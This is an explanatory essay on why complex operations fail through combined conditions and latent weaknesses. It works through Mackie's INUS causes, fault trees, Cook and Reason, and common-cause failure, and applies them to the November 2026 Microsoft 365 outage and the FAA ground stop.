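# Why complex operations fail through combined conditions and hidden assumptions

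## What does it mean for a failure to have several causes?

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen in organised human activity and how to prevent them. Much of it concerns complex operations such as hospitals, airlines, power grids and large computer services, in which many components (machines, programs, people, teams) depend on one another. Researchers in the field widely hold that serious failures in such operations seldom come from one fault. They think several conditions combine, each harmless alone, and that often someone was relying on an assumption that was no longer true without realising it. To judge this claim, we first need to know what "several causes" means.

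### A hospital loses power

Suppose a storm cuts the grid supply to a hospital with an intensive care ward. A diesel generator should start within seconds, but its starter battery has gone flat since technicians tested it three weeks ago. Batteries on the ward should then run the ventilators and monitors for an hour, long enough for someone to start the generator. These batteries are old and last eight minutes. The ward loses power for half an hour, and a patient dies.

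| Term | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | An unplanned event that causes a loss, such as deaths, damage or a long interruption of service | The ward loses power and a patient dies |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to an accident if other conditions are also present | The ward depends on the grid alone, because neither backup works |
| Defence | Anything meant to stop a fault from becoming an accident | The generator, the ward batteries, the monthly test |
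| Latent condition | A weakness that is present long before the failure and has no visible effect until other conditions join it | The flat starter battery; the worn-out ward batteries |
| Trigger | The last event before a failure, often an ordinary one | The storm cuts the grid supply |
| Contributing factor | A condition without which the accident would not have happened, or would have been smaller | The power cut, both battery faults, and a locked cupboard that delayed the nurses who ran for hand-pumped ventilators |
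| Root cause | The single underlying cause to which an investigation traces an accident | Perhaps the flat battery, perhaps a cut in the maintenance budget |

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) defines accident and hazard in much the same way, but adds that a hazard leads to an accident when it meets the worst conditions in the environment. That is why a hazard can last for weeks and hurt nobody. The hospital was in a hazardous state from the day the starter battery died, though nurses on the ward could not have noticed any change. Leveson also plays down the triggering event, arguing that the foundation for an accident is often in place years earlier and that if one trigger had not happened, another would have led to a loss. With both of the hospital's backups dead, any long power cut would have caused the accident.

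### Necessary in the case, sufficient only together

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie considers a house fire that experts attribute to a short-circuit. Mackie suggests they mean that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that were enough together to cause the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The short-circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the house would not have caught fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. Nor was it necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one too. Mackie calls this kind of cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

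The flat starter battery fits the description. It was not sufficient, for it lay flat through several quiet nights. It is not necessary for blackouts in general either, because the ward can lose power in another way. All its electricity, whether from the grid, the generator or the batteries, reaches the sockets through one distribution board, and if the board burns out the ward goes dark whatever the state of the backups. Write A for the power cut, B for the flat starter battery, C for the worn-out ward batteries and D for the burnt-out board. The ward loses power exactly when

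(A and B and C) or D.

The board was intact on the night of the storm, so A, B and C were each necessary for the failure, because the ventilators would have kept running if any one had been absent. If the board had burned out in the same minute, a fresh starter battery would have saved nobody. The original battery would then no longer count as a contributing factor by the "without which" test, even though its condition was the same. Mackie deals with this by holding that the ordinary claim that one thing caused another includes a further condition, that no separate sufficient set was present on the occasion. Investigators who use the test need to add the same condition.

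They also need to ask what would have happened without the factor, not just what regularly accompanies the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives a standard example of the difficulty. Factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock and workers in London go home a moment later, so a theory based only on regularities counts the hooters as a cause of the London workers going home. Suppose the street lamps outside the hospital go out whenever the grid fails, and only then. "Lamps out, and B, and C" predicts the blackout as well as "A and B and C" does, but relighting the lamps would not have saved the ward.

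The formula leaves out some background facts. The ward needed power because it had patients in it, and the storm mattered because the supply came by overhead line, but none of the letters stands for either fact. Mackie calls the background that one holds fixed a causal field. In the encyclopedia's example, a person's birth is not a cause of their death if the field already includes having been born, but with some ingenuity it can be counted as one if the field does not. So the number of causes an accident has depends partly on what the person counting them treats as background.

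### Cut sets

Engineers use the same logic in fault trees, which are diagrams with the unwanted event at the top and the faults that can bring it about beneath it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur, and an OR gate joins faults of which any one is enough. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual for NASA by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), defines a cut set as a combination of basic events that can cause the top event, and a minimal cut set as the smallest such combination. "Smallest" here means that every event in the set is necessary. {A, B, C} is a minimal cut set even though {D} has fewer members, because no two of the three would darken the ward. Adding a broken lift to {A, B, C} would produce a cut set that is not minimal.

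The hospital therefore has two minimal cut sets, {A, B, C} and {D}. The logic allows an accident to have a single cause, such as D. Stamatelatos and colleagues regard one-event sets as weak links, and engineers often concentrate their upgrades there.

Inverting the formula shows how to keep the lights on. The hospital must prevent D and at least one of A, B and C. It cannot stop storms, so it has to look after the board and one of the two sets of batteries. The handbook calls these combinations minimal path sets, and suggests "minimal prevention sets" as a more descriptive name.

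Analysts usually put a number on a tree by calculating the probability of each minimal cut set and adding the results, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. Suppose that a long power cut comes in one year out of ten, that the starter battery is flat on one night in fifty, and that the ward batteries are unfit on one night in twenty. If the three are independent, they coincide about once in 10,000 years. If the board burns out once in 2,000 years, the ward can expect about six blackouts in 10,000 years, and five of them will have a single cause. Now let maintenance slip until the starter battery is flat one night in five and the ward batteries are unfit half the time. The three-part failure then comes about once in a hundred years, a hundredfold rise with no outward sign until the next storm. (If one contractor neglects both sets of batteries, independence goes, and the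 true figure is worse than the multiplication suggests.)

The method has limits that affect everything built on it. A fault tree covers one top event, which either happens or doesn't, so this one leaves out the locked cupboard, which made the accident worse but didn't cause the blackout. The tree also includes only the faults that the analyst judged realistic. If nobody at the hospital thought of the distribution board, the calculation would give one blackout in 10,000 years instead of the correct six, and the tree would wrongly imply that every blackout needs three faults. Such gaps are hard to spot in a large analysis. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a full risk assessment for the Space Shuttle can have tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

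### From dominoes to combinations

Accident researchers described sequences of causes before they described combinations. Herbert Heinrich, who worked in insurance, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931 after reviewing 75,000 cases of injury and illness, most of them from plant managers. His first axiom, as reported in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, was that an injury invariably results from a completed sequence of factors, an idea remembered as a row of falling dominoes. Busch's Lund University thesis on Heinrich describes the model as linear and focused on direct causes. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner traced disasters to warning signs and mistaken beliefs that build up unnoticed for years beforehand. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) emphasized unforeseen interactions between small failures in tightly connected systems, and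 James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) emphasized latent weaknesses behind layers of defence. In a 2004 paper, Leveson replaced the chain of events as the basic model with STAMP, which treats accidents as failures of control.

### Cook's claims

The best-known short statement of the multiple-cause view is *How Complex Systems Fail*, an essay by Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago. The essay, usually dated to 1998, makes eighteen brief points. Cook argues that because the work is dangerous, people surround it with backups, training, procedures and rules, which stop most faults. Small flaws remain, mainly because removing them all would cost too much, but also because it is hard to see beforehand how a given flaw might contribute to an accident. A catastrophe therefore requires several flaws to combine. Cook holds that each is necessary but only the combination is sufficient.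 He concludes that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong" and that the habit reflects a social need to blame something specific. He gives reasons for these claims but no data, so they need testing.

In terms of cut sets, the claim about catastrophe is that well-defended operations have no one-event sets left. A plausible mechanism is that engineers keep removing single weak points, which leaves only accidents that need several faults. Suppose the hospital installs a second distribution board that can carry the ward alone. The failure of both boards then replaces {D}, and every remaining route to a blackout needs at least two faults. Stamatelatos and colleagues, though they work in a different tradition, come close to Cook when they warn that combinations of frequent and nearly benign events are often more detrimental to safety than rare, severe ones. But engineers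 can remove only the weak points that somebody has found, so an overlooked board could still cause a blackout by itself.

Real accidents can supply something like an experiment. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Leveson recounts that a few years earlier a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident, so open doors alone were not enough to cause a capsize. On the fatal voyage, the ship's speed, the shallow water and a car deck with no dividers to hold back the flood also contributed. This is the pattern Cook describes, and the safe crossing is better evidence for it than a list of flaws drawn up after the accident would be.

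Cook's claim is also trivially true if we count the patients and the overhead line as causes, because then no accident has ever had just one. For the claim to be worth testing, we have to count only faults and weaknesses, and decide in advance what belongs to the background. A catastrophe that followed from one fault, in an operation whose many defences were all working, would then be evidence against the claim.

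His rejection of root causes is a stronger claim, and it does not follow from joint sufficiency. Mackie's experts were right to say that the short-circuit caused the fire, though their statement was incomplete because it named only one indispensable part of a sufficient set. Some factors also matter more than others for prevention. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10 to 20 per cent of the basic events in a tree contribute significantly to the probability of the top event. On the first set of numbers above, a hospital that can afford only one repair should fix the distribution board.

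Cook's claim about how organisations choose which cause to name is better supported. Leveson calls the choice arbitrary. Investigators may stop at an event because it is familiar, because they can do something about it, or because it is politically acceptable. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged control cables, but the pilot landed safely through great skill. Federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and decided that the door needed only a fix to stop handlers from forcing it shut. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed, and 346 people died.

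A defender of root causes could reply that McDonnell Douglas named the wrong one, and should have named a floor that could collapse onto the control cables. The reply has some force, because that diagnosis would have pointed to the right repair. The two flights are also evidence against another of Cook's points, that an identical accident is extraordinarily unlikely because the pattern of latent failures constantly changes. That may hold for conditions like flat batteries and tired staff, but a flaw in the design of a whole fleet stays the same from one flight to the next.

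## How did the Microsoft 365 and US air traffic failures of November 2026 come about?

Two large failures in November 2026 show how the "without which" test works on real operations, and where there is too little evidence to apply it fully. On Thursday 12 November, millions of users of Microsoft 365, a suite of email, chat and office services, lost access to their email for almost 24 hours. On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. Microsoft has published a final report on its outage. The parties to the air traffic failure still disagreed about its cause on 2 December, the date of the latest accounts.

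### How Microsoft lost its email gateways

Outlook connects to Microsoft's mail service through a gateway server. Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems for Microsoft 365, each with a different design, and many services can switch between them when something goes wrong. Exchange Online, which handles email and calendars, relied on the primary gateway, while Teams, the chat and meetings service, was using the alternative one.

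In July 2026 Microsoft changed the software on its primary gateway servers to fix an earlier problem. It rolled the change out worldwide over several weeks, and the new software ran for more than three months without trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report. But the change contained a defect in how the servers handled incoming connections. Software locks let only one task at a time use a shared resource, so tasks that need the same lock have to queue. Engineers call this lock contention. Under heavy load, the queue could grow until a server ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding.

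A machine with more processor cores can run more tasks at once, so more of them can end up waiting for the same lock. In a statement reproduced in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained that this contention was worse on newer machines with more cores, while the company's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer. The test traffic also differed from real traffic. The tests therefore missed the defect, and nobody had a reason to look for it during three months of service without apparent problems.

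Two more conditions arose just before the outage. Nearly 14 per cent of the primary gateway's server capacity went out of service. Then a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out, according to the final report cited in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. This triggered a failover, an automatic transfer of work to a backup system, which moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that Exchange Online was using.

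The times below come from Information Age (converted from Australian time) and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft begins to deploy the change that contains the defect |
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the primary gateway |
| Next 15 hours | Isolated servers fail in some regions |
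| 16:20 | Engineers receive a high-priority alert about Exchange Online |
| Within two hours | More than 80 per cent of gateway servers are unresponsive |
| 19:20 | Engineers realise that missing servers, and not extra traffic overall, explain the high load |
| 22:00 | Restarts and workarounds have not restored service |
| 13 November, 00:30 | Engineers find that competing processes are blocking connections |
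| 07:20 | Engineers have reversed the July change on part of the capacity |
| About 10:00 | Service begins to stabilise |
| 16:10 | The main disruption ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Microsoft's traffic software steers users away from servers that stop responding, which normally keeps a service running. On 12 November it sent them to other servers with the same defect, and each became more likely to stall as its load rose. The gateway consists of thousands of capacity units, and the partitions between units and regions should have kept the failures local. According to iTnews, Lamanna wrote that the partitions failed "due to a separate issue", which he did not describe.

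The defect also made recovery slow. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change work quickly only on recent ones, and this change was months old, so engineers had to build an update that restored the earlier code. El Cronista lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, apply the patch, restart it again and return it to the pool. Engineers had earlier brought some servers back without the patch, but waiting users overloaded them. Teams and several other services recovered sooner than Exchange Online because, unlike it, they could stop using the faulty gateway.

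The disruption reached more than 70 countries. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) describes cancelled operations and disrupted cancer referrals in Britain's National Health Service, and cites an estimate by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group that losses were about $7 billion. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes.

### The load on each server

Two modest changes could together overload a gateway that had spare capacity. Microsoft's public statements give no load figures for individual servers, but simple arithmetic shows the effect. If the usual load on a server at the US peak is 1, losing 14 per cent of the servers with the same traffic raises the load on each remaining one to 1/0.86, or about 1.16. If Teams added a hypothetical 20 per cent to total traffic, the load with every server running would be 1.20. With both changes, it would be 1.20/0.86,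 or about 1.40.

Suppose also, again with invented figures, that a server with the July defect stalls at a load of 1.3 and one without it can carry 1.5. Neither change alone would stall a server, but the two together would stall one with the defect. At a quiet hour with 60 per cent of peak traffic, the load would be only 0.84 even with both changes, too low to stall either server.

Once servers start to stall, the load on the others rises quickly. If another tenth of the original fleet drops out, 76 per cent remains and each server's load reaches 1.58 times the usual level, more than even a healthy server can carry in this example. With 80 per cent of the fleet unresponsive, each remaining server would face six times its usual load. Bringing back a tenth of the fleet would reduce this only to four times, so the returning servers would stall again, and the overload could outlast the conditions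 that started it.

Lamanna said on 16 November that the 14 per cent was out because of an unrelated issue from the previous day. But Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final report of 20 November, attributes the reduction to planned maintenance, and IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft was deploying a new version of the service. The later account probably corrects the earlier one, though a fault could also have led to maintenance. The difference matters for prevention because a company can reschedule maintenance but not a fault.

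Sources also differ on which servers the 80 per cent refers to. Lamanna wrote of servers across "our fleet", which suggests a worldwide figure, but El Cronista takes the final report to mean servers in North America. If El Cronista is right, the worldwide share was smaller, and the sixfold load in the example would apply only to North American servers whose traffic stayed in the region.

### Removing one factor at a time

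The next table removes each factor in turn while leaving the others in place. The middle column follows from Microsoft's explanation, which nobody outside the company appears to have tested.

| Without this factor | Likely result on Microsoft's account | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| The July defect | No outage | How much spare capacity the gateway would have had |
| Load tests limited mainly to weaker machines | Microsoft might have found the defect before release | Whether stronger machines would have been enough without more realistic traffic |
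| The Teams failover | Probably no outage that day | How much load Teams added |
| The missing 14 per cent | Probably no outage that day | Whether Teams traffic at the US peak would have been enough by itself |
| Peak US traffic | No general failure at that hour | Whether the isolated failures would have spread anyway |
| Automatic rerouting | Fewer servers overloaded, but no service for users of the failed ones | How many servers would have stalled without it |
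| The failure of the partitions | A smaller outage | What went wrong with them, and how much they would have contained |
| The obstacles to a quick rollback | A shorter outage | How much shorter |

The first row has the firmest support. Microsoft states that the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the American peak were within normal operating limits even in combination, and would not have disrupted the service without the defect. The company is well placed to judge its spare capacity, but this conclusion is also convenient for it, since a rare software defect is easier to explain to customers than a gateway with too little capacity.

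The rows for Teams and the missing servers are less certain. Microsoft says the three conditions together exposed the defect, so the combination was sufficient, but each condition may not have been necessary. In the invented example, if a defective server stalled at 1.18 instead of 1.3, the Teams traffic at 1.20 would have started the outage alone. Lamanna said the capacity reduction had no impact by itself because the gateway had enough headroom, but press accounts quote no similar assurance about the Teams traffic.

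The timing of the failures suggests that peak traffic helped cause the outage. For 15 hours after the failover, the primary gateway had the defect, carried the Teams traffic and, according to the preliminary account, was already short of servers, yet only isolated servers failed. The general failure began at 11:20 a.m. in New York (16:20 UTC), during the busiest part of the American day. The comparison isn't perfect, because the isolated failures may have used up some of the spare capacity. They were also a warning, but according to the published timeline, the high-priority alert came at 16:20 UTC, when the general failure began.

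Cook claims that a catastrophe needs several flaws. Of the conditions listed, only the defect and the separate problem with the partitions were flaws, since failovers, busy mornings and maintenance are part of normal work. One flaw may therefore have been enough to cause an outage under normal conditions, but it took a second to make the outage global. This supports Cook's view of why the loss was so large better than it supports the idea that no single flaw could have caused an outage.

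Microsoft plans to do more than fix the defect. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, partitioned gateway capacity and a change to the way Teams traffic responds to failures. IBTimes UK describes internal plans that also include load shedding, or turning away some requests so that the servers can handle the rest. Removing the July change would only prevent a repeat of this defect, while these measures would also help against others because they limit how far an overload can spread.

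The company has also set a target of resolving future worldwide incidents within an hour, under an emergency programme called "Code Red". That looks ambitious, given that engineers took three hours from the first alert just to establish that the high load came from missing servers. In a memo of 23 November, the Microsoft vice-president Amanda Silver called the response a "fog of war", with diagnostic data scattered across tracking systems. Engineers had exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats.

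### How a remote site disrupted air traffic control

The FAA's telecommunications network carries radar data and radio signals between remote sites and the centres where controllers work. The defence contractor L3Harris owns and operates the network, and has been replacing its copper lines with fibre. At many sites this means installing a device that translates between the older and newer parts of the network. The devices are made by Juniper Networks, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) owns. Officials and most reporters call them routers, but in AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, says that the one involved in the outage was a "Circuit to Packet platform" and not a router.

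The work had a good record. In May, L3Harris (2026) advertised that it was adding 150 to 200 network paths a month with "zero operational disruptions". Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop* reports that the FAA had tested the Juniper router model for a year and that 68 earlier installations had gone well.

That record of 68 clean installations up to November was weaker evidence than it may have seemed. If each installation independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of 68 clean ones in a row would still be about one half (0.99^68). L3Harris and the FAA planned to convert more than 3,600 routers, so the same rate would mean about 36 failures.

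The sixty-ninth installation was at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the preliminary account that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. An L3Harris technician first tried to install the device on 21 October, failed, and suspended the work. He returned on 13 November and again had considerable difficulty. According to Bedford, the technician didn't know that the primary fibre line had a fault, which made the connection unstable and kept the device from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", which set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the wider network with messages.

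The flood amounted to about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reports that L3Harris had installed a new device at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier, and that when the device in El Dorado came on, the Amarillo equipment also began to flood the network. The messages overwhelmed older Cisco routers. The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) reports that these dated from 2001 and that the FAA said they were supposed to have been replaced in 2006.

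Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic began to report unreliable radar and communications. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) adds that the trouble affected both primary and backup lines at times. The FAA stopped departures at 3:54 p.m. Eastern time and lifted the order at 8:15 p.m., after L3Harris had blocked the two sites and the network had stabilised. (Some accounts give nearly five hours, apparently because they count from the first problems at about 3:30.)

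Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. All landed safely, helped by radio frequencies and radar feeds that kept working. The main harm was disrupted travel. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop, and more than 18,000 over three days.

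### Four explanations of the flood

By early December, the officials and companies involved had given four explanations.

| Who | Explanation | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Bryan Bedford, FAA administrator | A "bad installation" on a faulty fibre line | Why the device in Amarillo flooded the network too |
| Sean Duffy, transportation secretary | L3Harris configured and placed the device so that data looped, and monitored the network poorly | How the wrong configuration came about |
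| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse | Why 68 earlier devices caused no trouble |
| HPE | The device worked as the installer had configured it | How a broadcasting function came to be active |

The broadcasting function, which engineers call multicast, sends messages to many other devices at once. If a network contains a loop, copies of a message can keep circulating and multiplying, which could flood the network. Duffy told senators that something like this had happened. He didn't say where the loop was, and none of the public accounts includes a diagram of the connections.

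The function was not supposed to be active. "We thought we had that technology turned off," Bedford told reporters on 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *US aviation authority pauses installation of gear tied to messy flight halt*. He also said the FAA had seen nothing to show that the installation had changed the device's configuration. Two weeks later he blamed the installation. The FAA may have learned more in the meantime, but Bedford described his December findings as preliminary too. He also said the agency had been unable to interview the technician, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*, so his account of what the technician knew must rest on other evidence, which he did not identify.

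HPE's position is narrower than it sounds, because a device can work exactly as configured and still do great harm if someone has given it the wrong settings. Neri added that the device's intended use did not require multicasting, which supports the view that the setting was a mistake but doesn't show who made it.

The incompatibility L3Harris cites cannot have been sufficient by itself if the same model had worked with the old network 68 times. The change from copper to fibre doesn't explain much either, because the earlier installations were part of the same conversion. Something must have been different at El Dorado. The fibre fault is the obvious candidate, but the company's statement doesn't mention it.

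L3Harris also said it had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software modification. HPE said nobody had asked it for one. Both statements could be true if L3Harris meant Cisco, but that is a guess, and Cisco had not commented.

The four explanations are more compatible than the dispute over them suggests. A bad installation could have activated a setting that should have been off, and the resulting messages could have exposed an incompatibility with older routers. Each party has named a different part of what may be a single set of conditions that were together enough to cause the failure. Each has also chosen a part that puts most of the responsibility on others, though Duffy is a partial exception because he admitted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better.

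Money is also at stake, because Duffy wants $50 billion from Congress, partly for a new network that L3Harris would not own. MeriTalk quotes him asking for that sum at a White House briefing a month before the failure. His account could still be right, but the logs would be better evidence. Duffy told senators that L3Harris had not handed them over, while L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November.

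### What would have prevented the ground stop?

The evidence is thinner than in Microsoft's case, but the same test helps to show which parts of the story matter.

In the October attempt at the same site, the technician stopped when he could not install the device, and no national disruption followed. If the fibre fault was already there, which Bedford did not say, it was harmless as long as nobody continued the installation. On Bedford's account, either a sound fibre line or a second decision to stop would have prevented the flood that day. On the L3Harris account, neither would necessarily have prevented a failure, because incompatible routers would have remained in the network and another disturbance could have triggered one.

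Amarillo complicates Bedford's account because the device there had run for about three weeks without known trouble, and no official has reported a fibre fault or a forced installation at that site. The device seems to have been in a condition that did no harm until El Dorado disturbed it. L3Harris blocked both sites before the network stabilised, so the record doesn't show whether El Dorado alone would have produced enough traffic to disrupt the control centres.

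Turning off the broadcasting function everywhere would probably have prevented the flood, whatever the state of the fibre. The FAA acted on that view by having the function disabled on about 60 similar devices. If it was active on many of them, as the reporting suggests, it had been harmless in dozens of places for weeks or months. That would make it a latent condition, much like the July defect at Microsoft, and the easiest one to remove.

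The backup copper line is harder to judge. According to Bedford, the cascade spread into the network through this line, so a site without it might have lost its own connection without affecting anyone else. But he did not explain how the line and the device interacted, and a radio site with no backup would have been less safe the rest of the time.

Officials stressed the age of the Cisco routers, and the FAA said that the flood of connection attempts had destabilised older equipment. Age alone does not explain the failure, since the routers had carried the network for 25 years. A modern network might well handle 250 connection attempts a second, but no published test shows that newer equipment would have prevented this failure.

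Other factors affected how large the loss was more than whether it happened. L3Harris was doing the work on a Friday afternoon. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that when a senator asked why, Duffy said his department had considered El Dorado "a very remote location" with little or no effect on national airspace, and admitted that this was incorrect. The FAA generally schedules maintenance at major facilities for the night but had allowed daytime work at remote sites. At three in the morning, the same flood would have delayed far fewer passengers. Better monitoring might also have shortened the stop, because identifying the device took longer than Duffy would have liked.

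Bedford told the House subcommittee that a similar router problem in November 2009 had led to new procedures for changing the network safely. "I don't think those have been effective," he said, as reported in WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. The procedures may have seemed less urgent than they were because the 2009 failure did not ground flights nationwide.

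Duffy has promised that "this particular incident will not happen again". With broadcasting disabled, he may be right, but the network could still be flooded in other ways. Bedford said the failure had also exposed a design flaw that the FAA had taken steps to address, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris manages the network and to audit the FAA's supervision of it. The FAA is also considering having an outside company monitor the network.

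Meanwhile, the FAA has paused further installations. The Associated Press reports in Business Standard's *FAA halts installation of Juniper routers after air traffic disruption* (2026) that the agency has also turned off the Juniper devices already in place and gone back to the old Cisco routers that the flood overwhelmed.

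## Why do several layers of protection fail at the same time?

A well-run operation puts several defences between a fault and an accident, so a serious failure should require all of them to fail at once, which ought to be extremely rare. But in November 2026 the FAA's primary and backup lines at times had problems together, and Microsoft's partitions failed on the same day as its servers. The best-known picture of how this can happen comes from the British psychologist James Reason.

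### Slices and holes

In his 2000 article *Human error*, Reason compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese. A slice might be an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a nurse or a written procedure. The holes are weaknesses, and they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally hurt anyone, because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

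Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a nurse silencing a low-battery alarm during the storm. Their effect on the defences is usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, such as managers' decision to replace the ward batteries every ten years instead of every five. Reason thinks nearly all adverse events combine the two. He considers latent conditions the better target because people can find and remove them in advance, while the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. He compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one by one, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

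The idea of layers came from engineering. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the Swiss cheese model, traces it to an evening in 1987 when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and James Reason added the holes. Wreathall was thinking of "defence in depth", the nuclear industry's practice of backing up each barrier with another. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese a few years later.

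If the holes move about at random, they will line up only by bad luck, and each extra slice will make this much rarer. Reason gives part of another explanation when he says that latent conditions can both provoke errors in the workplace and leave long-lasting holes in the defences. One decision to cut staff could therefore weaken several slices. His drawing doesn't show this, because the slices are separate and nothing connects a hole in one with a hole in the next.

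### One in a million or one in a thousand

Suppose an operation has three layers of protection, and each fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. Perhaps the same contractor maintains them, or they all stand in a basement that floods. The shared cause occurs on one demand in 1,000, so all three layers fail together about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Testing a single layer would not reveal this, because that layer would still fail once in 100 demands.

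Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the simplest way to calculate it is the beta-factor model. Let q be the probability that one layer fails on a demand, β the share of those failures that comes from the shared cause, and n the number of layers. Then

P(all n layers fail) ≈ ((1 − β)q)ⁿ + βq.

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers the shared cause. In the example, the first is about 0.0000007 and the second is 0.001. (The failure of Microsoft's partitions would belong in the first term if it was a separate issue, as the company said.) The next table gives the result for other values, with q still at one in 100.

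| Share of failures from the shared cause (β) | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With β at 10 per cent, adding a fourth layer would barely reduce the risk of total failure. Finding the shared cause and removing nine-tenths of it would make a triple failure ten times rarer. A shared cause also gives an operator who sees one layer fail more reason to suspect the others. The chance that the other two have also failed is one in 10,000 if the layers are independent, but about one in ten in the example with a shared cause.

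The model is crude because it includes only shared causes that disable every layer, while a real shared cause might disable two out of three. β is also hard to estimate, since few operations have enough joint failures to work from. The 10 per cent here is only an illustration.

A software fault usually disables both the main system and an identical backup, so β is close to 1. In December 2014, a latent fault shut down the main flight server in British air traffic control, and the standby server, which ran the same software, shut down too. The failure affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. The first Ariane 5 rocket lost its main and backup guidance units in much the same way.

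### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One remedy is to make the layers different from one another. In N-version programming, several people or teams write separate programs to the same specification. All the programs run on each input, and a voter takes the majority result. The method should work very well if the programmers' mistakes are independent.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random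 tests before entering the experiment, and each was given a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results each produced per input with those of a twenty-eighth program that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, also failed on all of those. Program 20 failed on only 936 inputs in total, so chance alone would probably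 not have produced even one shared failure between the two.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the experiment. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

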